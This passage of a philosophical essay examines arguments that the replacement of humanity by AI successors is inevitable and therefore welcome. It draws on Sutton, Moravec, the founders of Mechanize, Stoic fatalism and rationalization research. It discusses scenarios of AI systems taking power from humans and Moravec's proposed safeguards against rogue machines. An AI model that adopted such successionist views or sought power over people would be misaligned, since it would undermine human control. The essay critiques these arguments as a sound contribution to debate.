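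Spencer's defenders can make a similar reply. Lillehammer, in *Ethics, evolution and the a priori*, shows that Moore and his contemporaries W. D. Ross and Hastings Rashdall all took Spencer's basic principle to be that conduct is good if its total effects are pleasurable. Spencer argued that denying this "creates absurdities", a claim a person can check without knowing any biology. Rashdall thought the biology was an afterthought. Lillehammer finds passages in Spencer that support this reading, though Spencer's views changed over time and his wider theory relied more on evidence than these critics allowed.

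If this reading of Spencer is correct, it is unfair to accuse him of inferring goodness from the direction of evolution. But then evolution matters only insofar as it produces pleasure, and Moore showed that it might not produce the most. Suppose a population of a billion people have lives barely worth living, with one unit of pleasure each, while a population of a hundred million have 20 units each. The smaller population has two billion units in total, twice as many as the larger. Jezos's hope for civilization at "grander and grander scales" has the same weakness, because a bigger civilization need not be happier.

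### Children of our minds

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He was cheerful about this because he saw the machines as humanity's offspring. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that intelligent machines "can be viewed as children of our minds". In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, he said that robots would no more make humanity extinct than a new generation of children makes adults extinct.

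The analogy between AI and children is a good answer to the objection that replacement is bad merely because somebody else ends up in charge. Every generation hands the world over to the next, and nobody thinks of this as a catastrophe. Many parents hope their children will surpass them.

Parents are usually glad, however, because of what they expect their children to be like. Moravec states a similar expectation in *Robot*, where he writes that the machines will "share our goals and values". Shared values would give people something to welcome, but without those values, the machines' origin in human laboratories would be little comfort. We can't tell from Sutton's forecast whether the machines will share our values, because he predicts that the most intelligent agents will gain power but not what they will do with it.

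In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) describes the transition in detail and relies on safeguards rather than family feeling. He foresees a "long, comfortable retirement" for the human race, which people fund by taxing robot companies. Only humans ever have the vote. Engineers build laws into the machines, modeled on Isaac Asimov's rules for fictional robots, and design them to enjoy their servitude. Law-abiding companies band together against any that go rogue. Superintelligence that grows without limit is too dangerous for Earth and has to live in space. Moravec does call the machines a possible "worthy successor", a phrase the AI commentator Daniel Faggella also uses, but few parents would treat their children the way he has people treat the machines. His welcome depended on people setting up these safeguards, which his forecast does not guarantee.

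Sutton takes a looser view of the family tie. He told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say that they are not us and be horrified. He was puzzled that people could choose something they feel so strongly about. But if it is a choice, the forecast does not settle it, and a person can accept all four steps of his argument and still choose horror. Sutton then needs a reason to choose pride, and kinship cannot be that reason because it is what he is asking people to choose.

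Patel replied that kinship would not be enough in any case. The Nazis were human too, and people who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing them power. He worried that entities nobody fully understands would gain enormous power very quickly, and calling them children does not help anyone understand them. He preferred a different use of the analogy, in which sensible parents don't plan for a son to become president but do try to raise him to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

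Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said parents can still give their children a good education. Their views were closer here than they may have sounded. According to NUS News, Sutton had told his Singapore audience that people who grow up where cooperation is not rational will not cooperate, and that he wanted a world in which AI finds cooperation natural. On this view, how the children turn out depends on their surroundings, so people need to know what those surroundings are before they can know whether to be proud.

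Inevitability adds little to any of this. A couple who learn that a baby is on the way have good reason to paint a room and buy a crib, but they love the baby for reasons other than its being unavoidable.

### Humanity's poor record

Sutton also thinks the present is not worth clinging to. He told Patel that people's feelings about succession have a lot to do with their feelings about change, and that those who think things are going well will naturally be suspicious of change. He thinks things are "pretty bad", since most people have no say over nuclear weapons and even citizens have little control over their own governments. He added that humanity may be the best thing so far, but that its record is far from perfect.

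He does not mean that people deserve to disappear. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interviewer asked him in 2026 whether humans would become irrelevant if his new lab succeeded. He said he didn't think so at all, and that the world would become more exciting for them.

A bad present makes improvement easier, since there is more room for it, but it does not show that any particular change is an improvement. Patel illustrated this with the example of a Russian in the early 1900s who could see that the tsar was governing badly. Patel said he would want to know whether the proposed change was like the Industrial Revolution or the Bolshevik Revolution "before signing on the dotted line".

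Someone might answer that when things are bad enough, any change is a good bet. This is true if the present is worse than the average alternative. Suppose we could score possible worlds from 0 to 10, and the alternatives averaged 5. A random change would gain 2 points on average from a world that scored 3, but lose 3 points from a world that scored 8. We cannot tell from Sutton's complaint about the present which case we are in, and his remark that humanity may be the best thing so far gives little reason to think a random change would help.

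Humanity's record also bears on the quality of its successors. Humans, whose judgment Sutton distrusts, will build and train them, and the governments he considers out of control will try to use them. If humans have managed their own affairs badly, that is some reason to doubt that they will design their successors well. Sutton could reply that the successors will redesign themselves and leave human faults behind. Perhaps they will, but he would have to defend that claim with evidence about the successors themselves.

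If anything, inevitability makes the complaint about the present less useful. Someone deciding whether to press the button needs to compare the present with what would replace it, but if there is no button, the present will end however good or bad it is.

### What full automation could bring

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, offer the simplest premise, that the benefits will outweigh the drawbacks. Their essay has a separate section, "Full automation is desirable", which begins by granting that someone could accept that automation is inevitable and still want to delay it. So they do not infer that automation is good from the fact that it is coming.

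They expect great material abundance, and cures that could dramatically lengthen the lives of billions of people now alive. They think automating the industries behind innovation would start an unprecedented age of invention. People might eliminate chronic pain, sharpen their minds, shape their own moods and feel more joy than anyone does today.

If all this came true and the costs were tolerable, most people would have excellent reason to be glad. The founders write that the upside will "likely far exceed the costs", but they describe only the upside and never estimate the costs. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether the net benefit is positive, however large the upside.

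Keller objects that this part of the essay offers possibilities but no evidence, and describes one of the downsides it leaves out. Governments now depend on their citizens' work, which gives them a reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. A government that could get everything it needed from machines would lose that reason. Something similar already happens in countries with abundant oil or minerals, where rulers can concentrate on controlling the resource instead of treating people well. Under full automation, people would have to count on the kindness of their rulers or on whatever power they had left without jobs, and Keller thinks neither is reliable.

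Moravec drew nearly the opposite lesson from oil. He pointed out in 1993 that Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had spread their new wealth widely among their citizens within a single generation, providing free health care and education, while foreign workers did much of the labor. This is evidence that people can live well when their government doesn't need their work. But it covers only citizens, and the welfare of the foreign workers, who correspond to the robots in Moravec's analogy, also counts. Moravec also assumed that people would keep the vote in the age of robots and use it to protect their incomes. Both examples suggest that the benefits depend on political arrangements that the founders do not discuss.

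It is also unclear how many of the benefits require *full* automation. Cures come mostly from laboratories and clinics, and machines could take over research without also teaching children or running courts. The founders might answer that partial automation will lose out to full automation, but this repeats their argument for inevitability and does not show that full automation would be better.

The founders do not present their case as a defense of replacement, and it would be even weaker as one. A cure helps people only if whoever controls the machines decides to develop and distribute it. People who stay in control could choose to have the things on the founders' list, but if AI systems hold the power, people will get those things only if the AI systems want them to.

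The founders use inevitability only to reduce the choice to sooner or later. They prefer sooner, partly because delay would also delay the cures. But inevitability is not their reason for thinking the cures are good. If offered the button, they would presumably not press it, and they would cite the same benefits as their reason.

### The harm of fighting in vain

Inevitability matters much more to an argument about resistance. Fighting usually costs something, and if nobody can prevent replacement, people who try to prevent it pay the cost for nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that resistance prevents replacement, $V$ the amount by which replacement would make the world worse, and $c$ the cost of resisting. As a way of preventing replacement, resistance is worth its cost only if

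$$pV > c.$$

If replacement is inevitable, then $p = 0$. The left side is zero, and resistance is not worth any cost at all.

This is a good argument, and it needs the inevitability premise, because it would fail if we had the button. But it does not depend on $V$. The advice to stop fighting is the same whether replacement would be mildly annoying or the worst thing that ever happened, so the advice cannot be evidence of how bad replacement would be. A commander who cannot hold a town may surrender to spare the people in it, and his surrender would not show that he wanted the other side to win. In the terms used earlier, the argument can support acceptance but not endorsement.

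The argument has limits even as a case for acceptance, because it considers only whether resistance can prevent the outcome. People may also resist to gain time or secure better terms. Keller expects labor unions to fight self-driving cars in vain and thinks the delay will lead to deaths. Yet he also sees dignity in a doomed fight that preserves a better world for even one more day.

Huxley's critics raised the worry about futility in his own time. In his August 1893 reply, *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, Stephen feared that if humanity took on the cosmos it might "get the worst of it". Huxley himself expected conditions on Earth to decline eventually, and he doubted that human power or intelligence could ever stop that. He still thought people could and should do a great deal in the meantime to reduce suffering.

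Sutton gives a different account of the harm. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go the way one wants, because other people want a different future and the result is conflict. He advised people to work on their own goals and families, which they can control much better than the universe. He also said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people.

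Conflict is harmful, but people who work to bring about succession also have a plan for the whole future, and many others dislike it. If it is aggressive to want the future to go one's own way, they are being aggressive too. Sutton's preference for voluntary change is even harder to reconcile with his forecast. If succession will happen whatever anyone does, it will happen to people who object to it, so it could be voluntary only if everyone came to agree. But the first step of his argument is that people do not agree on how the world should run.

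### A dilemma for the argument from inevitability

If a premise added to the argument from inevitability shows that replacement would be good, it therefore does so whether or not replacement is inevitable. Successors who flourished, shared our best values and treated people well would be just as welcome if humanity had chosen them freely. If the premise doesn't show that replacement would be good, the argument still rests on the invalid inference from "unavoidable" to "good".

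A successionist might combine several weak premises, giving a little weight to the kinship, rather more to the cures, and some to humanity's failings. This is a reasonable approach, since people decide most difficult questions by weighing many partial reasons. But if the combined reasons are too weak to justify welcoming replacement, the certainty that it will happen cannot make up the difference, because replacement would be just as certain if the reasons against welcoming it were overwhelming.

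Inevitability can still change how confident people are that they will get what they already have reason to want or fear. Someone with good independent grounds for welcoming AI successors can look forward to them without worrying that a treaty or a war will prevent them. The same certainty gives no reason for gladness to someone who has good grounds for thinking the successors would be terrible.

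## What Stoic acceptance licenses

The Stoics made the strongest philosophical case for wanting what must happen. They thought a wise person who knew something was fated would want it, even if it was illness or their own death. If they were right, anyone who knew that AI systems would replace humanity should want that too, whether or not they could show that the successors would flourish or share our values. Sutton's advice to concentrate on what one can control sounds Stoic.

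Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BC. Chrysippus, its greatest theorist, led it from about 230 to 206 BC. No complete work by either man survives, so historians piece together their views from later writers, many of them hostile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism*, the school taught that a rational god, Zeus, is present throughout the world and directs it down to the smallest detail, and that fate is the working out of his plan. Chrysippus defined fate as an "eternal and unalterable series of circumstances", a definition the Roman writer Aulus Gellius quoted from memory in *Noctes Atticae*.

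The Stoics held a stronger view of inevitability than Sutton or the founders of Mechanize, who leave the timing and form of the future open. Even so, the Stoics expected people to sail, run for office and call the doctor.

### What is up to us

The Roman-era Stoic Epictetus says near the start of his *Discourses* that the gods have put only one thing in our power, "the right use of appearances". An appearance is the way something strikes a person, such as the thought that an insult is unbearable. People cannot choose which appearances come to them, but they can decide whether to agree with them. The Stoics called this agreement assent and held that it is up to us, while our bodies, our property and other people's behavior are not.

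We can still influence many things that are not up to us in this sense. A woman can improve her health by exercising, but her health is not up to her, because an infection could ruin it anyway. "Not up to us" is therefore a much broader category than "inevitable". A Stoic would agree that replacement is not up to any of us, but he could still try to influence it, just as he cooks dinner even though whether he eats tonight is not up to him.

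The Stoics' theory of value fits this division. They held that virtue is the only good, vice is the only evil, and everything else is "indifferent", meaning that it makes a life neither better nor worse, so a virtuous person is as happy under torture as before. But they called some indifferents "preferred", such as health, wealth and education, and others "dispreferred", such as sickness, poverty and ignorance (examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). It is normally right to pursue the preferred ones, so a wise person tries to stay healthy even though health will not make her happier.

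For the Stoics, humanity's place in the world would be a preferred indifferent at most, so losing it would be no reason to despair or to celebrate. Brennan (2000) explains in *Reservation in Stoic Ethics* that they defined emotions as false beliefs that something indifferent is good or bad. On their theory, a person elated about AI successors makes the same kind of mistake as a person who dreads them, and succession could not be an "unalloyed good". Few people today believe that torture leaves a life no worse, as the theory implies, but anyone who uses the theory to calm people who fear succession must also apply it to people who welcome it.

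### Acting with reservation

The Stoics also had to explain how someone can seriously pursue health without being miserable when she falls ill. Their answer was that she should act "with reservation". In Seneca's examples, a wise person thinks things like "I shall sail, if nothing occurs".

Many scholars, following Brad Inwood, have taken the "if" to be part of what the person wants. She wants to be healthy unless Zeus wills otherwise, and nothing can frustrate such a desire. To see why, let $h$ mean "I am healthy tomorrow" and let $z$ mean "Zeus wills that I not be healthy tomorrow". She wants it to be true that

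$$\lnot z \rightarrow h.$$

But everything happens as Zeus wills, so $\lnot z$ is true exactly when $h$ is true. Her desire therefore amounts to $h \rightarrow h$, which is true whether she is healthy or ill. Brennan objects that a desire this empty cannot guide anyone's actions. It would give her no reason to eat or to keep away from cliffs.

On Brennan's own reading, the Stoic has a plain desire to be healthy and also a belief that she will be healthy unless something prevents it. The desire leads her to see a doctor, and the belief prepares her for failure. If she wakes up ill, her desire has failed, but she is not surprised, and she replaces that desire with a desire to be ill. Seneca supports this reading when he writes that things do not always go as the wise person desired, though they do go as he thought, and that failure hurts less when people have not promised themselves success.

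If Brennan is right, the Stoics separated giving up the struggle from giving up the distress, although acceptance usually combines them. A person who acts with reservation prepares to meet the outcome without distress, but keeps struggling until she knows what it is. Someone who campaigns for a treaty to stop replacement, thinks it will probably fail, and is ready to bear that calmly is acting as the Stoics recommended.

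### The dog and the cart

The best-known Stoic image of fate is a dog tied to a cart. Hippolytus reports it in *The Refutation of All Heresies*, an early Christian survey of rival doctrines. If the dog is willing to follow, it goes freely as well as by necessity, and if it is unwilling, the cart drags it. The Stoics held that people are in the same position with respect to what is fated for them.

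The dog has a good reason to walk, since walking hurts less than being dragged. But it has the same reason whether the cart is going to a meadow or a slaughterhouse, so a dog that walks willingly need not think the destination is good. The image also doesn't help people who promote replacement, because the dog does not pull the cart, while engineers who build more capable AI systems help move the world toward the outcome they call inevitable.

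Seneca draws a similar lesson in Letter 107 (*Seneca Epistles Book 3*), written to his friend Lucilius, whose slaves have run away. He tells Lucilius that this is no more remarkable than being spattered with mud in the street. Winter brings cold, he says, and we must shiver. He thinks it best to endure what we cannot reform and to follow God without complaint, as a good soldier follows his commander. He then translates verses by Cleanthes, who led the school between Zeno and Chrysippus, which end with the claim that "the willing soul Fate leads, but the unwilling drags along".

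Lucilius needs this advice because the slaves have already gone. It would have been bad advice for the slaves before they ran. They could have told themselves that fate had made them slaves and that only a weak person struggles against fate. But they were fated to escape, and nobody could have known this until they tried.

Seneca also goes further than the image of the dog when he says that we should *welcome* our orders. His reason is that a god guides everything and the universe is beautiful, with all our future sufferings woven into it. This comes close to endorsement, but it rests on the god's guidance, which a dog on a rope does not have.

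### Chrysippus's two conditions

Chrysippus stated more exactly when a person should want what is fated. The passage survives in Book 2, chapter 6 of *The Discourses of Epictetus*, in a 1916 translation. As long as he does not know what will follow, he holds on to whatever is better suited to getting the things that accord with nature, such as health, because God made him able to choose them. But if he knew that he was fated to be ill now, he would want to be ill. A foot, if it had a mind, "would wish to get muddy". (The 1916 translation ends the quotation from Chrysippus before the remark about illness, but Brennan attributes that remark to him too.)

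The switch from wanting health to wanting illness requires knowledge, and the Stoics held that a wise person believes only what could not be false. Brennan points out that such a person would not even believe that she will be healthy tomorrow, only that it is reasonable to expect it. By that standard, a forecaster who gives replacement a 95 percent chance does not know that it will happen.

Even if replacement is certain, the word "now" matters. Chrysippus knew that he would die. If knowing that something will eventually happen were reason enough to want it, he should have wanted to die as soon as he understood that he was mortal, and he should have stopped looking after his health. He went on choosing health because he did not know that he was fated to be ill or to die that day. Someone who is certain that replacement will come, but not when or in what form, is in the same position. She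 might want it to happen eventually, since that is all she knows. In the meantime, under Chrysippus's rule, she should go on pursuing what accords with nature, which for a Stoic includes life and health.

The second condition is that the order of the world is rational and good. The foot gains nothing from getting muddy; it gets muddy because the walker has somewhere to go. If the walker were sleepwalking into a swamp, the foot could know that the mud was coming and have no reason to want it.

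Epictetus also writes that ears of corn ripen so that someone can reap them, and that praying for people never to die is like cursing the corn by praying that nobody reaps it. He praises Chrysantas, a soldier who was about to strike an enemy when he heard the bugle sound the retreat, and held back because he thought it better to do what his general wanted. Like the walker, the farmer and the general each have a purpose. For the Stoics, Zeus has a perfectly good purpose for the whole universe. Brennan notes that they would therefore have considered it false, and blasphemous, to say "It would have been better if I had not gotten sick."

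Orthodox Stoics therefore did endorse what happens. They still preferred health to illness, but they judged each event right because it belongs to a perfectly good plan. If Zeus merely recommended that a Stoic be ill today and left her free to refuse, she would have the same reason to agree.

This reason is too general to favor replacement. If governments banned advanced AI forever, the ban would be part of Zeus's plan too, and Stoics would have to welcome it just as much.

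### Without Zeus

Most people who discuss AI today do not believe that Zeus plans everything. The first half of Chrysippus's rule holds without that belief, because people have ordinary reasons to pursue health, such as feeling better and being able to do other things they care about. The second half is harder to defend. A person who knows she is about to be ill has an ordinary reason to prepare for it and bear it calmly, but none to want it. Some technologists put the evolution of the universe in Zeus's place, but evolution has no purpose that replacing humans could serve.

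Scholars disagree about how much the ancient Stoics' ethics depended on their theology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Julia Annas takes the ethics to be largely independent of the physics, which includes the theory of Zeus, while John Cooper considers the two thoroughly intertwined. Cooper helped to develop an interpretation on which we should choose health over illness because, when we cannot see the future, this is usually the most responsible way to follow Zeus's will.

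If Annas is right, a person who does not believe in providence can still hold that virtue is the only good and that how she responds to events matters more than the events themselves. This gives her a reason to face replacement with courage and fairness, but not a reason to want it. The modern revival of Stoicism as a practical philosophy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with cognitive behavioral therapy, uses this part of the doctrine. A patient can learn to question the thought that an event is unbearable without believing that the event serves a plan.

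The seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza worked out how necessity can help people in a world without purposes. In an essay from the late 1670s, Leibniz treated him as the leader of a "sect of the new Stoics". Forman explains in *Leibniz and the Stoics* that Leibniz thought this sect dangerous because it held that everything happens by mechanical necessity, which ruled out purposes in the world.

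Spinoza argued in Part 5 of his *Ethics* (1677) that the more the mind understands things as necessary, the more power it has over its emotions. He observed that people grieve less over a loss once they see that they could not have prevented it, and that nobody pities babies for being unable to talk or walk, because everyone regards infancy as natural and necessary. If most people were born as adults and only a few as babies, he wrote, we would pity the babies.

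Spinoza's argument is a case for acceptance. His examples concern how much people suffer over a loss, and he does not conclude that the loss was a gain. By "good" he meant what we certainly know to be useful to us, and proving that a harmful thing had to happen doesn't make it useful. He also held that each thing strives, as far as it can, to continue existing, which hardly suggests that humans should be glad to be displaced.

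Spinoza comes closer to endorsement at the end of the *Ethics*, where he describes an "intellectual love of God", a joy that arises from understanding things through God, whom he identifies with nature. But the joy comes from the understanding, so a doctor with a fatal disease may enjoy working out how it spreads through her body and still wish she did not have it.

Friedrich Nietzsche went further. In *The Gay Science* (1882) he resolved to learn to see what is necessary in things as beautiful, and he called this *amor fati*, love of fate. In *Ecce Homo*, written in 1888, he described human greatness as wanting nothing to be different, in the past, the future or all eternity, and he insisted that one must love the necessary, not merely bear it. This is endorsement, and he did not base it on providence. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) he mocked the Stoics for wanting to live according to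 nature, which he considered wasteful, merciless and without purpose.

Nietzsche therefore offers the successionist an attitude of endorsement, but no argument that replacement is good. He sets himself the task of loving what is necessary, without inferring that it is good, and treats success as a sign of strength. A reader who does not already share this ideal has no reason to adopt it just because something is inevitable. The ideal also applies to everything that happens, so a person who achieved it would love smallpox and the protests against AI as much as replacement.

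### The lazy argument

Opponents of the Stoics said that belief in fate should make people give up. Cicero sets out their reasoning, known as the lazy argument, in *de Fato*, a dialogue he wrote in 44 BC after Caesar's murder:

1. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
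3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument works the same way without fate, if we say only that it has always been true that you will recover, or always been false.

Chrysippus rejected the first two steps. He distinguished simple events from compound ones, which are fated together with something else. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he is also fated to sleep with a woman, so it would be absurd to say that he will father Oedipus whether or not he does. You may likewise be fated both to call the doctor and to recover because you called. It can then be true that you will recover but false that you would recover whatever you did.

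The lazy argument is valid only for simple events. Under the inevitability premise, replacement is a simple event, like the death of Socrates, but the reasons people give for the premise describe a compound one. In Sutton's four steps, researchers have to figure out how intelligence works and then choose not to stop at the human level. AI systems cannot take over unless somebody builds them, just as Oedipus could not be born without a father. If replacement is fated, so is a great deal of work by particular people, and replacement will happen because they do that work.

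Anyone who still insists that replacement is simple has to apply the lazy argument to both sides. If resisting replacement is pointless because the outcome will be the same whatever people do, then trying to bring it about is equally pointless.

Chrysippus's answer shows that effort can be effective, but not that we make it freely. If you are fated to call the doctor, it may seem that calling was never in your power. Cicero reports that Carneades, a leading critic of the Stoics, similarly argued that if earlier causes produced everything, nothing would be in our power, although some things plainly are.

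Chrysippus replied with the example of a cylinder and a cone. Neither starts down a slope without a push, but after the same push the cylinder rolls straight while the cone spins and veers off, because their shapes differ. Events likewise push people by making impressions on them, and a person's own character determines whether she assents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, given the push and its shape, neither solid could have moved differently. Critics can reasonably doubt that this amounts to freedom, but the example explains why we can attribute an action to the person who does it. If an engineer accepts a job building humanity's successors, the offer was the push, but the decision was his, and a Stoic would not accept fate as an excuse for it.

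### Accepting things for other people

Most of the Stoics' examples are things that happen to the person trying to accept them, such as illness, exile or execution. Replacement by AI would happen to everyone. People could lose power over their own affairs or, if humans died out, lose their lives.

Epictetus extended his advice to other people's deaths. He told parents to remind themselves, while kissing a child, that the child might die tomorrow, and his comparison with the corn is about praying for people in general. But he was advising parents on how to bear a loss, and a parent who follows the advice does not agree to the death on the child's behalf. Similarly, a dying woman who has accepted her death may refuse further treatment, but her doctor's acceptance of it does not entitle him to stop treating her without asking, because the decision is hers.

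Epictetus's principles support this distinction. He told his students never to lay claim to anything that was not their own, and other people's assent does not belong to them. By that rule, Sutton can embrace succession for himself and try to persuade others to do the same, but he cannot accept it for them. His peace of mind is not evidence that they have agreed or should agree.

The comparison with corn does not fill this gap. Individual ears are cut at harvest, but the farmer keeps seed for the next year and somebody eats the bread. Calling AI successors next year's crop assumes that they would be a worthy continuation of humanity, which the comparison does not establish.

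The timing of acceptance matters as well. Chrysantas lowered his sword when he heard the bugle. If he had lowered it earlier because he expected an order to retreat, he would have disobeyed the order he had, which was to fight. In a passage Brennan quotes, the emperor Marcus Aurelius likewise tells himself to try to persuade people, and to act against their wishes if justice requires it. Only if someone stops him by force should he turn to calm acceptance and use the obstacle to practice some other virtue.

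Assenting to an event before it happens can also help cause it. Suppose a town will fall only if its defenders stop fighting, and they stop because they have heard it is sure to fall. The forecast comes true, but the defenders' resignation was fated together with the defeat, just as Milo's match was fated together with his opponent. Serenity after the town has fallen carries no such risk, because it can no longer affect the outcome.

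### What calm is good for

A Stoic could accept all these limits and still say that distress over replacement is useless. If replacement cannot be stopped, the distress is an added harm, and if it can be, a tired and frightened person is less likely to stop it. Seneca argues in Letter 107 that people face a danger bravely when they have prepared for it long before, while the unprepared panic at trifles. Epictetus recommended rehearsing even a trip to the public baths by imagining the people who splash, shove and steal, so that a bather could aim both to wash and to keep his temper.

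One might object that distress is part of caring about something, and that fear often gets people to act when a cool judgment would not. The Stoics answered that the judgment is enough. A wise person who judges that her child needs a doctor will run to fetch one without being terrified. This is plausible for a wise person, but the Stoics thought almost nobody was wise, and some ordinary people probably would stay at home if they felt no fear. Others freeze when afraid. How much distress helps may well differ from person to person, and the Stoics were too confident that distress never helps.

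The Stoics were right that calm is compatible with effort, so their advice is useful to people who disagree about replacement, and following it doesn't require thinking that replacement would be good. A diplomat who hopes to prevent replacement will negotiate better with a clear head, and so will one who believes it is certain and wants to protect people when it comes.

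## How expecting an outcome makes people like it more

The Stoics expected a wise person to want whatever she knew was fated. Experiments in social psychology suggest that ordinary people often do something similar without trying. When they learn that an outcome is likely, they tend to rate it as better than they otherwise would, even if they dislike it. Psychologists call this rationalization. The forecast changes how good the outcome looks to a person without her arguing from "it will happen" to "it is good", so she has no occasion to notice that this argument is missing a premise about value.

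### Sour grapes and sweet lemons

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster calls the result an adaptive preference, because the fox has adjusted what she wants to what she can get. In sour grapes, a wanted outcome loses its appeal as it becomes less likely. Psychologists call the opposite adjustment "sweet lemons", where an unwanted outcome becomes less unwelcome as it becomes more likely, as when someone stuck with a lemon decides that it tastes good. William and Claire McGuire combined the two in 1991 in their "rationalization postulate", which holds that people find an event more desirable the more likely they think it is.

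The fox also changes her mind about a fact, since she now believes the grapes are unripe. That would be a good reason to leave them if it were true, so rationalizing can feel like learning something.

The best-known explanation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with their actions, and they reduce it by changing a belief or an action. For example, someone who has trouble choosing between two apartments will often rate the one she took more highly after signing the lease, and the other lower.

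However, she chose the apartment, and she changed her ratings afterwards. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, point out that most research on dissonance had these two features. They wanted to know whether people also rationalize events that they did not choose and that have not happened yet. System justification theory, which Jost had helped to develop, gave them some reason to expect this. According to the theory, people defend existing social arrangements whether or not they are responsible for them or benefit from them. A voter who dislikes the candidate who is about to win has two conflicting thoughts, "he will be president" and "that would be bad". She can do little about the outcome, so she comes to think it would be less bad.

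Earlier surveys found that people tend to expect what they like. In one, ratings of the probability and desirability of 39 possible future events had an average correlation of 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Before the 1980 US election, the correlation between preferring a candidate and expecting him to win was 0.51. But these figures could come from wishful thinking, in which people expect something because they want it. Someone who both expects and welcomes AI successors may likewise have started with either attitude. To test whether expecting an event makes people like it more, a researcher has to change how likely it seems and see whether people's liking for it changes too.

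Other theories make different predictions about such an experiment. According to reactance theory, people value a freedom more when it is threatened, and they resist the threat. According to another theory, people savor good prospects and dread bad ones, and do both more intensely as the event becomes more likely.

| Theory | A wanted outcome becomes less likely | An unwanted outcome becomes more likely |
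|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | People want it less | People mind it less |
| Reactance | People want it more | People mind it more |
| Savoring and dread | People enjoy the prospect less | People dread it more |

### An election and a tuition bill

In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, Kay and colleagues surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, at a Palo Alto shopping mall and on Stanford's campus. Each survey began with a forecast, supposedly from experts who had predicted the last four presidential elections to within one percentage point. The five versions of the forecast ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, from 1 to 9.

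Republicans rated Bush lower as his chances fell and Gore higher as his chances rose. The evidence for both trends was strong (p < .001, where *p* is the probability of a trend at least this strong if the forecasts made no difference). Democrats rated Gore lower as he looked more likely to lose (p < .05). They also rated Bush a little higher as he looked more likely to win, but this trend missed the usual threshold of .05 (p = .07). So the evidence for sweet lemons was firm among Republicans but only suggestive among Democrats. The 88 independents and undecided voters showed no reliable trend for either candidate.

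The forecasts did not win partisans over to the other side. The paper's statistics imply that party accounted for about 16 times as much of the variation in ratings of Bush as the forecasts did, and about 10 times as much for Gore. Republicans who expected Gore to win disliked the idea less than other Republicans did, but still much more than Democrats did.

A forecast that Bush will win also implies that many people support him, which a Democrat could reasonably take as a sign that he has some merits. To rule this out, Kay and colleagues ran a second study in which the forecast contained no information about popularity. They told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a tuition change over the next three years. The change was either an increase or a decrease, and either very large or small. Students rated it from 1 (extremely undesirable)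 to 15 (extremely desirable).

Students minded a large increase less when it was more likely, and they found a large decrease less attractive when it was less likely. For small changes, the stated chance made no reliable difference. The students still preferred paying less, and they rated decreases far above increases throughout. A rating that rises from 2 to 5 on a 15-point scale is still well below the neutral point of 8, so a person can come to dislike an outcome less without endorsing it.

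The percentages also changed students' beliefs less than one might expect. When Kay and colleagues gave the same information to 183 other students and asked how likely the change was, the average answers on a nine-point scale were 4.26, 4.63 and 6.00 for the three stated chances. Students who fully believed the trustees' estimate might have shifted further.

### Why only people with a stake shifted

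In both studies, the people who rationalized were the ones who had something to gain or lose. This fits the theory. If an outcome hardly matters to someone, expecting it does not clash with anything she wants, so she has no need to rationalize it.

Kay and colleagues use the same idea to explain why the McGuires found no evidence for their own postulate. The McGuires asked students to list good and bad consequences of various events, one of them a substantial rise in ticket prices for major sports events. The students did not list more good consequences when an event was more likely, whether the event was attractive or unattractive. Perhaps ticket prices did not matter enough to them. An earlier experiment by Tom Pyszczynski supports this suggestion. People who thought they had a good chance of winning a lottery found the prize more attractive than people who thought their chances were poor,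 but only when the prize was large.

Kay and colleagues' explanation is plausible, although they offered it after the McGuires' experiment had failed. Their own evidence on stakes also has gaps. Independents differ from partisans in many ways besides caring less who wins, and a large tuition change differs from a small one in size as well as in how much students care about it. But the two studies have different gaps, and their results agree.

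### What happens when there is still a way out

Decades of evidence also supported reactance. In a 1966 experiment, Jack Brehm and colleagues let people pick a record as a gift, then told them one of the records was not available. People rated that record much more desirable than before. If they had been rationalizing, they would have decided it wasn't very good.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that how people respond to a restriction depends on whether it is absolute, meaning certain, complete and permanent. People who lost the chance of a free record could still buy it. The psychologists predicted that people with no way around a restriction would rationalize it.

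They first tested this on 76 undergraduates. All of the students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read instead that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, and that they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

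Compared with the control group, students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favorably (β = 0.26, p = .04), and those who thought it might still fail viewed them less favorably (β = −0.18, p = .06). Here β is a standardized regression coefficient, which measures the size of the effect. Both effects were larger among students who drove often (β = 0.41 and −0.40, p = .02 for each), and neither appeared among students who seldom drove.

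The first two p-values are borderline, one just under .05 and the other just over it, and the groups were small. With about 25 people in each, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least

$$d \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{25}} \approx 0.8$$

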